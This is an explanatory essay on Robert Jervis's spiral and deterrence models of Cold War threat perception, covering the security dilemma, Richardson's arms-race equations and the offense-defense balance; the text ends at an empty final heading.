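# The spiral model and the deterrence model as explanations of Cold War threat perception

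## What problem were the two models meant to solve?

The spiral model and the deterrence model are two explanations of how rivalries between states become dangerous. The American political scientist Robert Jervis contrasted them in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In the spiral model, threats and arms provoke a rival that wanted only security, and each side's hostility increases the other's. In the deterrence model, concessions or apparent weakness encourage an aggressive rival to demand more. Both bear on a choice that Western governments faced after 1945 in dealing with the Soviet Union, since threats would make the Soviet leaders more dangerous if they were frightened, and concessions would do so if they were bent on expansion.

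The Cold War ran from the mid-1940s to 1991. In 1945 the victors over Germany divided the country into occupation zones, and Soviet troops stayed on in Eastern Europe, where Communist parties took full control within a few years. President Harry Truman promised in 1947 to support governments under Communist pressure, Joseph Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the United States and its allies founded NATO in 1949. In June 1950 Communist North Korea invaded the South, starting a war that lasted until 1953. Between 1958 and 1962 Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin and then placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, which brought the two sides closer to nuclear war than at any other time. A long relaxation of tension, called détente, produced an agreement on Berlin in 1971, a first treaty limiting strategic arms in 1972 and the Helsinki Accords on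 European borders and cooperation in 1975. Tension returned around 1980, after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and both alliances planned or deployed new missiles in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, agreed to deep arms cuts and let the Communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

### The argument in Washington

Jervis, in *Psychology and Security*, recalls that the main American debate of the late 1940s was over whether to build up arms and take a stiff diplomatic line, pursue conciliation, or combine the two. The evidence was already hard to interpret. In a speech on 9 February 1946, Stalin asserted that capitalism would inevitably lead to war. US Supreme Court Justice William O. Douglas called the speech a "declaration of World War III". The historian Marc Trachtenberg (2021), in *My Story*, finds that phrase a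 little exaggerated but counts the speech among the opening shots of the Cold War.

Thirteen days later George Kennan, the diplomat in charge of the American embassy in Moscow, sent Washington an explanation. His cable, *The Charge in the Soviet Union (Kennan) to the Secretary of State* (Kennan, 1946), which historians call the Long Telegram, traced Soviet conduct to an old Russian sense of insecurity. It had begun as the fear of a farming people on an open plain, and had become the fear of rulers who sensed that their government compared badly with Western ones. Kennan argued for strength rather than reassurance, because he thought Russian rulers had learned to seek safety only in destroying rival powers and never in compromise with them. He wrote that they respected force and that Soviet power usually withdrew where it met strong resistance, so an adversary with enough strength, and an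 evident readiness to use it, would rarely have to use it.

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, drew a different conclusion from much the same history. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to the president dated 23 July, Wallace (1946) described a thousand years of invasions, the foreign armies that had tried to destroy the Soviet state after 1917, and its near defeat by Germany in 1941. He also listed what the United States had done since the end of the war: $13 billion for the War and Navy Departments, atomic tests at Bikini, continued production of bombs, new long-range bombers, and a search for air bases across half the globe. He asked how it would look to Americans if Russia had the bomb, 10,000-mile bombers and bases within a thousand miles of the American coasts, and the United States had none of these. Wallace wanted Washington to find out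 what the Soviet Union thought essential to its security and to agree to reasonable guarantees, even if critics called it appeasement.

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had already taken a position similar to Wallace's, urging an early approach to Moscow about the atomic bomb. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* argued that demanding internal change in Russia first would breed resentment, and that trust was more likely to bring about such change. But a note in Truman's papers at the Truman Library (1946) records that by that July every Cabinet member except Wallace had approved the instructions to the Secretary of State, who was about to resume negotiations in Paris. Truman later asked Wallace to resign.

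Kennan and Wallace agreed that the Russians were afraid, but disagreed about whether anything the United States did could relieve the fear. This makes the choice after 1945 harder than it first looks, because even a frightened government may be impossible to reassure. Soviet officials were also guessing at American intentions. Novikov (1946), in *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*, warned the Soviet leadership that September that the Truman administration meant to impose American political, military and economic domination on the world.

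### Anarchy and the security dilemma

Accounts of why two frightened governments could not simply explain themselves to each other usually begin with anarchy, which in the study of international politics means the absence of any authority above states. No court or police force can hold a government to its promises, so each government must watch its rivals' capabilities (what their forces could do) as well as their intentions (what they mean to do with them). Capabilities are at least partly visible, but intentions are hidden and can change. Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a state that knows its neighbor is peaceful today cannot rule out aggression later, and cannot credibly guarantee its own future conduct either.

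This creates the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. The bombers on Wallace's list are an example. An American planner could see them as protection against a Soviet attack on Western Europe, while a Soviet planner had to consider what they could do to Soviet cities. The bombers could alarm the Soviet planner even if neither planner wanted war or new territory.

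The term "security dilemma" comes from John Herz, a political scientist in exile from Germany. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) opened with the world of two blocs and atomic bombs and treated it as the extreme case of a very old problem. Wherever groups live side by side with no higher unity over them, each has reason to fear attack or domination. Each acquires power to escape the power of the others, which makes the others feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition has no natural stopping point.

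The British historian Herbert Butterfield had a very similar idea at about the same time, in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*. He wrote of "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people with no common power over them live in fear of one another. Butterfield was more pessimistic than Herz. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz's thought, Butterfield saw no prospect that leaders and diplomats would overcome their mutual suspicion.

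Butterfield and Herz also differed over how much the idea explains. Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler compare the two in an essay for *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (Immerman, Labrosse and colleagues, 2022). Butterfield thought the predicament was everywhere, but Herz allowed exceptions. His example was Nazi Germany. Ambition rather than fear drove its aggression, and the states it threatened needed to deter it. The question is still open. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete.

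Herz's exception calls for a distinction between two kinds of state. A security seeker would accept the status quo if it felt safe. An expansionist state is willing to make sacrifices and take risks to change the status quo for reasons other than safety; some of the literature, following the political scientist Charles Glaser, calls such states "greedy". Few states are wholly satisfied, as Jervis notes, and almost all will improve their position at someone else's expense if they can do so safely and with little sacrifice. Expansionist states therefore stand out for how much they will risk, not for being discontented. Nazi Germany, for example, was prepared to risk its own survival for the chance to remake the world.

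This sorting is rough, and it breaks down when a state expands in order to feel safe. Jervis's example is Japan in the 1930s. Its leaders expected a war with the West, wanted the raw materials to survive one, and concluded that Japan had to dominate Asia. Although this can be called a search for security, Jervis finds it hard, even in retrospect, to think of anything that would have made Japan secure on terms the United States and Britain could accept. The motive makes little practical difference to such a state's rival, because in Jervis's judgment conciliating a government whose fear nothing can relieve is as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor. A state can also seek security on one issue and expansion on another, or change from one decade to the next. Policymakers therefore have to ask from the start whether a rival is afraid and whether its fear will respond to anything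 they do.

### What Jervis added

Jervis grew up during the period he later studied. In *How I Got Here* (2020), he remembers pestering his parents in the late 1940s about what the United States should do when Soviet forces shot down American aircraft. He assumed the planes were innocent and learned much later that they had been spying. According to Columbia University's *Robert Jervis (In Memoriam)*, he received his doctorate from Berkeley in 1968, held posts at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles, and had a chair at Columbia until his death in 2021.

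The idea for the two models came from a conference on deterrence at Berkeley in about 1964. Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the founders of deterrence theory, gave a public talk, and so did Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist and a prominent critic of that theory. In *An Interview with Robert Jervis* (Jervis and Gavin, 2019), Jervis says he came away thinking that the two men disagreed about the Soviet Union, and so about what threats or conciliation would do in that case, but not about how the world works in general. He concedes that this reading is debatable but still thinks it essentially right.

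"Threats cause wars" and "weakness causes wars" cannot both be universal laws, but each can be true of some adversaries. The dispute is then about which kind of adversary a state faces, which is a matter for evidence. Jervis built his 1976 chapter on that premise. Booth and Wheeler trace its spiral model to Butterfield's Hobbesian fear and its deterrence model to Herz's exception. They say the task Jervis set for governments was to work out which situation they were in and then choose the policy to match. Jervis presented these earlier ideas as rival diagnoses with opposite prescriptions, while accepting that both models simplify.

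Jervis's other contribution was psychological. He argued that leaders' mistakes follow patterns, whereas specialists in the 1970s tended to assume that leaders see the world fairly accurately and that their mistakes are random. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, whom he had taught and mentored, list several of these patterns in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*: people want their beliefs to be consistent, resist changing them, and see others' behavior as more calculated than it is. Both models include such errors. According to a course note from MIT OpenCourseWare, each model has a government adopting a policy in the false belief that it will make the other side comply, but the false beliefs are opposite. Jervis himself, according to the same note, wrote only of "deterrence". The label "deterrence model" was adopted later for convenience, and it covers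 less than deterrence theory, the general study of how threats prevent attack.

Jervis told Wheeler in 2014 that he thought of "spiral model" and "security dilemma" as meaning the same thing. Keeping the terms apart is more useful, since the security dilemma is a situation and the spiral model is an account of how hostility can grow out of it. States may face a security dilemma and, with luck or skill, avoid that hostility.

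Jervis admits that he began with a strong bias toward deterrence. That bias weakened as he read more theory and history, and he became more sympathetic to the spiral model. As late as 2020, he described his conclusions about the Cold War as fluid.

### Wants, beliefs and effects

The spiral model and the deterrence model each include claims about what a state wanted, what its rival believed it wanted, and what effects its actions had. Much of the difficulty in applying either model comes from treating these claims as one, when evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

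The Korean War shows the difference between an adversary's aims and its willingness to take risks. Jervis reads documents released from the Soviet archives in the 1990s as showing that Stalin authorized the North Korean invasion only because he was convinced that the United States would not resist. Western leaders in 1950, and many scholars after them, took the attack as proof that he would run high risks to enlarge the Communist world. They were at least partly right about his aim but probably wrong about his willingness to take risks, which mattered more for predicting his next move.

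The effects of Soviet policy toward Turkey and Iran don't reveal what Moscow wanted. Stalin's government had pressed both neighbors hard after the war. In a closed party meeting in June 1957, Khrushchev called this stupidity because it had pushed the two countries toward the United States and Britain. Jervis thinks Khrushchev was almost certainly right that the pressure had left the Soviet Union less secure. But Khrushchev never said whether Moscow would have settled for less, or whether he objected only to the clumsiness of the pressure. Either a state seeking security or an expansionist one could have made this mistake.

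An action's effects may also not match the motives behind it. In Jervis's example, a state acquires nuclear weapons in order to expand, then finds that it must be more cautious because it has become a possible target. Another state might want the same weapons only for safety and grow more ambitious once it has them.

Novikov's 1946 telegram is good evidence of what a Soviet ambassador told his superiors about American aims, but it is poor evidence of what those aims were, and it does not show that Stalin believed it. Kennan's telegram, though influential, is also poor evidence of Stalin's aims.

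## How does each model explain a conflict getting worse?

In both models, one government acts, its rival interprets the act and responds, and the first government then interprets the response.

### The spiral model

Suppose two neighboring states want only security, and one enlarges its army as a precaution. The other sees the new divisions but not the motive behind them, so it becomes more suspicious of its neighbor and enlarges its own army or looks for allies. The first state knows it meant no harm, so it does not recognize this reply as self-defense. It concludes that the neighbor is hostile and that its own precautions were too small, so it adds to them. After several rounds, each state may have wider aims than it had at the start and be readier to fight for them. This process can lead two governments with only minor differences to a confrontation or a war.

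Jervis (1976) traces escalation to the security dilemma, and adds that leaders make it worse by holding inflexible images of their own intentions and their rival's. In a thread about the book, the political scientist Paul Poast compares the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma (Poast 2021, *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"*). In that game each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had armed. Jervis also draws on the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson, whose equations model each country's armaments as growing in response to its rival's. Richardson described such a race as what "people would do if they did not stop to think".

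In a passage from his book quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website, Jervis reasons that once two states lose their unwarranted fear of each other, both can be reasonably secure with some level of arms. The spiral model therefore does not call for disarmament.

The standard example of the spiral model is the period before the First World War. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898 under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who expected Britain to become more accommodating once the fleet could seriously damage the Royal Navy. Britain instead built more ships and settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. Many Germans saw these agreements as encirclement, and by 1914 German leaders believed their position would worsen with time.

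In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) is not sure that the case fits, because governments before 1914 may have judged one another's intentions fairly accurately. Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office wrote a memorandum on what Germany wanted, Thomas Sanderson wrote a rebuttal, and Jervis thinks we still cannot be sure that British policy rested on the right answer. Even if Germany did not seek domination, its power, restlessness and paranoia made it a menace, and Britain could not safely have let it win another European war. Jervis also suspects that the Germans would have fought in July 1914 even if they had known that Britain would join France and Russia against them.

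In one sense he does think misperception caused the war. If the leaders had foreseen four years of fighting, they would probably have preferred to make concessions. But they misjudged what the war would be like, while the spiral model requires them to have misjudged how hostile the other side was.

Evidence that Germany wanted war would not by itself refute the spiral model. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, points out that a critic would also have to show that insecurity did not produce Germany's interest in war. That would be hard to show because, in Jervis's account, German leaders believed that events would lead to either "world power or decline", so they could have been both ambitious and afraid.

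### Why leaders misread the reply

Leaders know that other governments' intentions are hard to read, but they generally believe that their own are clear, especially when they have no plans to expand. Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that they therefore rarely try to see their actions through an adversary's eyes. In the autumn of 1950, China intervened in Korea as American troops advanced toward the Chinese border at the Yalu River. Secretary of State Dean Acheson had seen no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them.

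The same assumption can make an arms buildup look free of risk. Richard Perle, then an aide to Senator Henry Jackson, once argued that the United States should build up its arms if it was in doubt about Soviet intentions. He reasoned that if the Soviet Union was aggressive, the United States would need the arms, and if it was not, the United States would only have wasted money. This reasoning leaves out the possibility that the buildup itself would frighten a peaceful Soviet Union into hostility.

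The political scientist Stephen Van Evera, in the MIT OpenCourseWare course note, separates three beliefs that work together. Leaders underestimate how aggressive their own conduct is. They believe the rival forced them into whatever aggression they do admit. They assume the rival knows this. When the rival responds with hostility, they therefore see unprovoked malice from a government that knows it is in the wrong and is only testing their nerve. They expect such a government to back down if they stand firm, so they become firmer just when the rival is most alarmed.

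Leaders make the same error in hindsight. After China entered the Korean War in 1950, American officials could explain the intervention only by unremitting Chinese hostility to the United States. India, then a bystander, understood the Chinese point of view. But when China attacked India in 1962, the Indian government saw the attack as unprovoked and decided that future cooperation was impossible.

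States often fail to recognize each other's cooperative acts. In 1973 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Richard Nixon that the status quo in the Middle East was unacceptable. Jervis suggests that Brezhnev may have thought he was meeting an obligation to consult about threats to peace. The Americans took his words as a threat, and when war broke out that autumn they felt Moscow had violated the spirit of détente by not warning them. Crises and new weapons also attract more attention than restraint does. The Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after 1945, for example, made little impression in the West.

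Expectations then make a government less likely to change whatever image it already has. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed people playing cards with the suits and colors reversed. People found these cards harder to identify than normal ones, and sometimes took them for normal cards at first. Jervis argues that decision-makers likewise tend to fit new information to the theories they already hold.

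Jervis does not think it is necessarily irrational to interpret new evidence to fit existing beliefs. The psychologist Charles Osgood, who explained the Cold War as a spiral of misperception, pointed to Westerners who distrusted a proposal as soon as the Soviets praised it. Jervis replied that such distrust is logical for anyone who believes the Soviets are aggressive. No one can revise a well-supported theory every time a fact fails to fit, and governments must also allow for deliberate deception. Interpreting evidence this way can therefore preserve a correct image of a rival as easily as a false one, so finding signs of it in a government's files does not show that the government was wrong.

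Jervis believes that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. The evidence for this is uneven, because historians and political scientists study conflicts more than peaceful relations, and so know little about how accurately governments that get along perceive one another.

### Different mistakes, different spirals

In *Three Types of Spirals*, Van Evera complains that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and distinguishes three causes. One is the security dilemma alone, in which neither side misperceives anything, but a state knowingly alarms its rival because it sees no other way to be safe. Van Evera calls this a tragedy and prefers to reserve the name "spiral model" for conflicts that misperception feeds.

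Some of those conflicts begin with deliberate threats. A government believes that other states generally give way under pressure, applies pressure, and meets resistance. It decides the pressure was too mild and applies more. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, the Japanese leader Hideki Tojo and the American general Curtis LeMay. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare also include Tirpitz's reasoning about the German fleet. The remedy is for governments to learn that threatened states are more likely to resist, often by joining forces, than to side with the state threatening them.

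Other spirals begin when one government unintentionally injures another because it does not understand what the other cares about. Van Evera's examples include the advance to the Yalu and Wilhelm II's failure to see that Britain had a vital interest in keeping any one state from dominating continental Europe. National myths contribute to such errors. Governments and schoolbooks flatter the country's past, partly to build patriotism, and a public that has never learned of its country's aggressions cannot see why a neighbor would resent or fear it. Van Evera's remedy is honest history and closer study of the rival's interests. That might have helped Acheson, but it would do less for a government convinced that everyone yields to threats.

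### The deterrence model

In the deterrence model, a conflict starts to get worse when the defender misjudges an expansionist state and grants a limited demand in the hope of satisfying it. The expansionist state knows that it wants more and assumes that the defender knows this too, so it takes the concession as a sign of fear. It then makes a further demand and backs it with threats. The defender may eventually warn that it will fight, but the expansionist state has already seen it retreat, so it dismisses the warning and may go far enough to start a war.

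Poast compares the deterrence model's view of the world to the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other, and the one who swerves loses. A collision is worst for both, so each tries to convince the other that he will not swerve. If a rival is certain to stand firm, the best reply in Chicken is to give way, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma it is to stand firm as well. A reputation for resolve is therefore very valuable in Chicken, because a defender that seems likely to give way encourages its opponent to press on. Jervis notes that war can still follow if one side wrongly expects the other to retreat and commits itself irrevocably.

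The usual illustration of the deterrence model is the appeasement of Hitler. Britain and France accepted the return of German troops to the Rhineland in 1936 and the annexation of Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September they agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, and in March 1939 Hitler occupied Prague. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, but that summer Hitler doubted whether Britain would fight. According to Jervis, by September Hitler expected both countries to enter the war but doubted that they would continue it once Poland had fallen.

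British leaders assumed Hitler could see that they would fight on, so they did little to convince him. A similar error feeds a spiral when leaders assume that an adversary can see their peaceful aims, as Acheson did with China.

Some of the reasoning behind appeasement also followed the spiral model. Jervis describes a British belief in the 1930s that German hostility came largely from fear of encirclement, and traces it partly to lessons the British had drawn from the First World War. He treats this as a rare exception to the rule that governments overlook a rival's fear.

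Jervis doubts, however, that a better understanding of Hitler would have kept the peace. If Britain and France had understood him, they would have fought much earlier, when the balance of forces favored them. If Hitler had understood them, he might have found a way to fight on better terms. Both sides preferred war to the concessions that peace required. In Jervis's view, the opponents of appeasement were right about Hitler's aims but failed to see that only war would stop him. The 1930s are better evidence that concessions can fail than that threats would have worked.

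In Van Evera's restatement, the spiral model contains one misperception and the deterrence model contains two. In a spiral, one state punishes its rival and wrongly expects better behavior in return. In the deterrence model, the appeaser makes a concession and wrongly expects better behavior in return, and the appeased state then wrongly expects the appeaser not to carry out its later threats. The count depends on the wording of the spiral model. In Jervis's 1988 version, both states wrongly see each other as a menace, which makes two errors. In Van Evera's version, threats anger or frighten the rival, and the rival need not be mistaken about anything to react this way.

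### Why the deterrence model is not deterrence theory

Glaser lists five assumptions in the deterrence model:

- The adversary is highly expansionist.
- The two states have few interests in common.
- The adversary understands that the defender is a status quo power and no threat to it.
- The adversary takes concessions as evidence of weak resolve.
- A state's credibility on one issue depends closely on what it does on others.

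In Jervis's formulation of deterrence theory, one state deters another by convincing it that the harm from being punished for an action, multiplied by the probability of punishment, is greater than the value of the action. If a government values a province at 10 and puts the harm from the threatened punishment at 50, it will hold back as long as it thinks the chance of punishment is greater than one in five.

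The inequality is the same whether the government wants the province out of greed or as a buffer against attack. Glaser notes that even a state satisfied with its borders may be willing to start a war to make itself more secure, so its neighbor may still need to deter it. Someone who accepts the spiral model's picture of the adversary can therefore also believe in deterrence.

The inequality also doesn't show whether a retreat over one issue lowers p on another. Under the deterrence model it does, a view drawn from the second wave of deterrence theory, the work of Schelling's generation in the late 1950s and 1960s. There is little evidence for a close link. Jervis looked at the years after the American defeat in Vietnam for signs that others had lowered their estimate of American resolve. The Soviet Union acted against American interests, and European allies doubted American promises, but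 neither was a sharp break from the period before. He later remarked that both sides in the Cold War had suffered little from retreats they had expected to be damaging.

Glaser mainly criticizes both models for leaving out states that are both greedy and insecure. The adversary is secure in the deterrence model, and insecure but not greedy in the spiral model. If an adversary is both greedy and insecure, a buildup could increase its fear and a concession could encourage its ambition, so neither model's prescription would be safe by itself.

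| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary wants | Mainly security | Expansion, even at high risk |
| How it sees the defender | As a threat | As no threat, and perhaps as weak |
| Common interests | Large enough to bridge the differences | Small |
| Credibility across issues | Loosely connected | Tightly connected |
| Mistake that makes matters worse | Threats meant to produce restraint | Concessions meant to satisfy |
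| Predicted effect of threats | More fear and hostility | Restraint, if the adversary believes them |
| Predicted effect of concessions | Less fear and better behavior | Further demands |
| Prescription | Conciliate | Stand firm |

### A disagreement about the adversary

Jervis warns that rising hostility may reflect a conflict of aims that existed from the start, so a long exchange of threats does not by itself show that the spiral model applies. Tension between the United States and Japan grew throughout the 1930s and ended in the American oil embargo of 1941 and the attack on Pearl Harbor four months later. Each side misperceived the other, but Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than accept that dominance. The exchange mostly showed that their goals were already incompatible.

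Historians disagree in the same way about the Seven Years' War, which Britain and France fought from 1756 to 1763. Patrice Higonnet argues that nobody wanted the war, and that the two governments turned an insignificant quarrel into a major war by countering each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey answers that they were fighting over mastery of North America from the beginning. He says the early clashes were small only because each side underestimated the other's willingness to fight and hoped to win quickly and easily. Both accounts describe the same sequence of moves, so a historian would need to know what each government would have settled for to choose between them.

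A conflict can also get worse without either side misperceiving the other's hostility, because contesting an issue puts influence and reputation at stake. American intelligence analysts described this problem in 1953, when the United States was considering military pressure to bring about an armistice in Korea. They judged that the Communist governments would probably agree to an armistice if they faced a clear choice between concessions and heavy losses before military action began. But the analysts thought it would be extremely difficult to present that choice in advance, and that once military action had begun, Communist prestige would be more deeply involved and an agreement harder to reach.

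Jervis shared the 1960s spiral theorists' interest in misperception but criticized their arguments. In 1968 he wrote that Osgood and others had stated their case in nearly universal terms while offering few historical cases that it explained well and ignoring many that contradicted it. They had also applied findings about individuals to governments without enough care. His main criticism was that they had assumed that fear of the West lay behind apparently aggressive Soviet behavior, with little or no evidence. Supporters of deterrence needed similar evidence for their own view of Soviet aims. Jervis concluded, as he had after hearing Schelling and Rapoport, that the two camps disagreed because they judged Soviet intentions differently, not because their values or methods differed.

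In 1976, Jervis advised people debating policy to recognize what they are arguing about and to ask what behavior by the adversary would test their view, as quoted on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study site for military students. Germany was at the center of both world wars, but Poast notes that Jervis needed both models to explain them.

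## When does mutual fear turn into a spiral?

Many rivals who fear each other build up arms for a few years and then stop, still wary but unwilling to spend more. The spiral model therefore needs an account of when each side's responses to the other shrink and when they grow. Richardson's equations, which Jervis drew on, offer a mathematical account.

### Richardson's equations

Richardson was a Quaker physicist who also studied weather and turbulence. According to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, he began writing equations for the causes of war while serving in the Friends Ambulance Unit during the First World War. Let *x* and *y* be the arms of two countries. Their rates of change are:

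d*x*/d*t* = *r*₁*y* − *f*₁*x* + *c*₁

d*y*/d*t* = *r*₂*x* − *f*₂*y* + *c*₂

Here *r* is reaction to the rival's arms, *f* is fatigue (the cost of maintaining one's own arms), and *c* is grievance, a standing complaint that leads a country to arm regardless of what its rival does. The race stabilizes only if the product of the two countries' fatigue terms exceeds the product of their reaction terms.

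Suppose both countries have a fatigue of 1 and a grievance of 1, with all rates per year, and both start with no arms. If each has a reaction of 0.5, each side's arms settle at 2. With a reaction of 0.9, they settle at 10. With a reaction of 1.1, they grow without limit, passing 17 after ten years and 500 after forty. An observer would have trouble predicting this growth early on, because after one year each side's arms are at 0.95 with a reaction of 0.9 and 1.05 with a reaction of 1.1.

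Because stability depends on the products, a country that reacts weakly can offset a rival that reacts strongly. With fatigue and grievance still at 1, a country with a reaction of 2 and a rival with a reaction of 0.4 settle at arms levels of 15 and 7. Adding a third country can make a stable pair unstable. Two countries with reactions of 0.6 each settle at 2.5, but if a third joins and each reacts to both of the others at that rate, the arms of all three grow without limit.

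Grievance can also be negative, which means that a country is content. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, shows that two contented countries can still race. If each has a grievance of −1, a fatigue of 1 and a reaction of 1.1, they disarm when both start with fewer than 10 units of arms and race when both start with more. They race although neither wants anything from the other, which is the spiral model in its purest form. Richardson suspected that much of what people blamed on aggressive intentions was "really only defensiveness" and that, in his terms, they had mistaken reaction for grievance.

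Richardson tested his equations on the defense budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against total spending, the points fell close to a straight line, and its slope implied that reaction exceeded fatigue by about 0.73 a year. But he had only four points, and Smith adds that spending could have accelerated in the same way if each country's own arms industry was driving it, or if both sides were responding to a third country. Later statistical work has found little evidence of stable equations of this type.

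The result also depends on whether each country reacts to its rival's total arms, which Richardson called fear, or to the gap between its rival's arms and its own, which he called rivalry. If both react only to the gap, the race always settles. Richardson thought rivalry had some effect but could not be the whole explanation, since arms races do occur.

The equations contain no decision to go to war, and nothing in them explains why one pair of countries reacts more strongly than another.

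### What makes states react strongly

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is the offense-defense balance, which is whether the available means make it easier to attack or to defend. The second is distinguishability, which is whether an observer can tell defensive weapons and postures from offensive ones.

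The offense-defense balance affects arms races by changing how much each side must spend to offset the other's arms. Suppose fifty cents of defense offsets a dollar of offense. If one side adds a dollar of arms, the other can restore its safety with fifty cents, the first answers with twenty-five, and the exchange dies out after about two dollars in total. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.10, each reply is larger than the one before. These two cases correspond to Richardson's reactions of 0.5 and 1.1.

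The balance also affects crises, because it determines whether a state does better by striking first or by waiting. If the first blow would decide a war, even a government that wants peace may attack because it fears being attacked. Over the longer term, states that expect short wars keep large forces ready, recruit allies in peacetime, and treat ambiguous moves as threats because waiting for better evidence is too risky.

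Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offense and defense matter as much as the weapons themselves. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century had persuaded most European governments that the attacker would win the next war too, so their armies rushed to attack in 1914. They found that trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favored the defender. The navies did not rush, because everyone knew the danger that mines, submarines and coastal forts posed to an attacking fleet. The governments were just as suspicious of each other at sea as on land, but they hurried only where they thought attacking gave them an advantage.

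After the First World War, Britain and France expected defense to have the advantage again. They armed slowly and posed little danger to Germany, so a Germany satisfied with its position could have felt safe. But Hitler wanted to expand, and his generals looked for ways to avoid another trench stalemate. A weak security dilemma removes one cause of war, but it doesn't restrain an expansionist state and may make that state's opponents complacent.

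Governments can sometimes change the balance between offense and defense by agreement. In 1922 Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. The Japanese fleet was then too small to win far from home, and the American fleet had no secure bases from which to attack Japan. A Japanese diplomat described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense."

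If defensive forces look different from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming others, and states that only want security can recognize each other by the weapons they buy. A state planning to attack has to build offensive forces first, which warns its neighbors. States can also agree to ban the weapons most useful for attack.

Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds and gave each a nuclear version:

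| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: security seekers behave like aggressors. *Nuclear version:* vulnerable missiles aimed at each other | A security dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe. *Nuclear version:* well-protected land-based missiles |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives warning. *Nuclear version:* missile submarines that the other side can hunt down | Doubly stable. *Nuclear version:* missile submarines that nobody can find |

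Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world, although it could have been doubly stable if leaders had correctly understood the weapons they had. Jervis thought most of history belonged in the top right cell, because attacking is usually harder than defending, but the armies that guard a border can usually also cross it.

### Where nuclear weapons fall

No one can defend a city against nuclear weapons, but Jervis counted second-strike capability as the equivalent of a defensive advantage. An attack makes no sense if the attacker will be destroyed in return, and both sides can have this protection at once. It was also cheap for the United States, which in the 1970s spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself. If the Soviet Union tried to build a force that could disarm the United States, Washington could offset this by spending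 much less on protecting its own missiles.

The usual roles of offensive and defensive weapons are then reversed. Missiles aimed at cities are defensive, since a government could credibly threaten to fire them only in reply to an attack on itself or its closest allies. Defenses that protect cities are offensive, as are warheads accurate enough to destroy missiles in their silos, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. Submarine-launched missiles came closest to Jervis's ideal. They were probably too inaccurate to hit many military targets, and one side's submarine missiles did not threaten the other's, so each side could build as many as it liked without giving its rival a reason to respond.

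This holds only if governments believe that the ability to retaliate is enough. If they take the number of warheads as a sign of resolve, or think they could fight a limited nuclear war, they have reason to match each other's arsenals again. Jervis thought American officials could weaken such beliefs by consistently calling them nonsense. The American promise to defend Western Europe was harder to deal with, because a United States able to threaten nuclear strikes on an ally's behalf also posed some danger to the Soviet Union.

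### Can anyone measure the two conditions?

Jervis admitted that he knew no simple way to tell whether offense or defense had the advantage. Governments had misjudged this before both world wars, in opposite directions. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early studies concluded that $20,000 missiles had made half-million-dollar tanks obsolete and restored the advantage of defense. Later studies cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to judge which were right. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, cites an argument by the political scientist James Fearon that the frequency of war over broad historical periods does not follow the offense-defense balance as the theory predicts.

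It is no easier to judge whether offensive forces can be distinguished from defensive ones. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said at the interwar disarmament talks that whether a weapon was offensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive. Forts can also help a state expand. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister predicted in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would change their foreign policies once German fortifications kept France out. A state seeking security may also want offensive forces, for example to retake lost ground or help an ally.

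Jervis replied that some cases are clear even if the line between offense and defense is not, and most delegations at those talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. That is a fair defense of the theory in extreme cases. In ordinary cases, judging the balance by who won explains nothing, and judging it by the weapons alone may miss what the leaders believed.

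### How much suspicion can peace survive?

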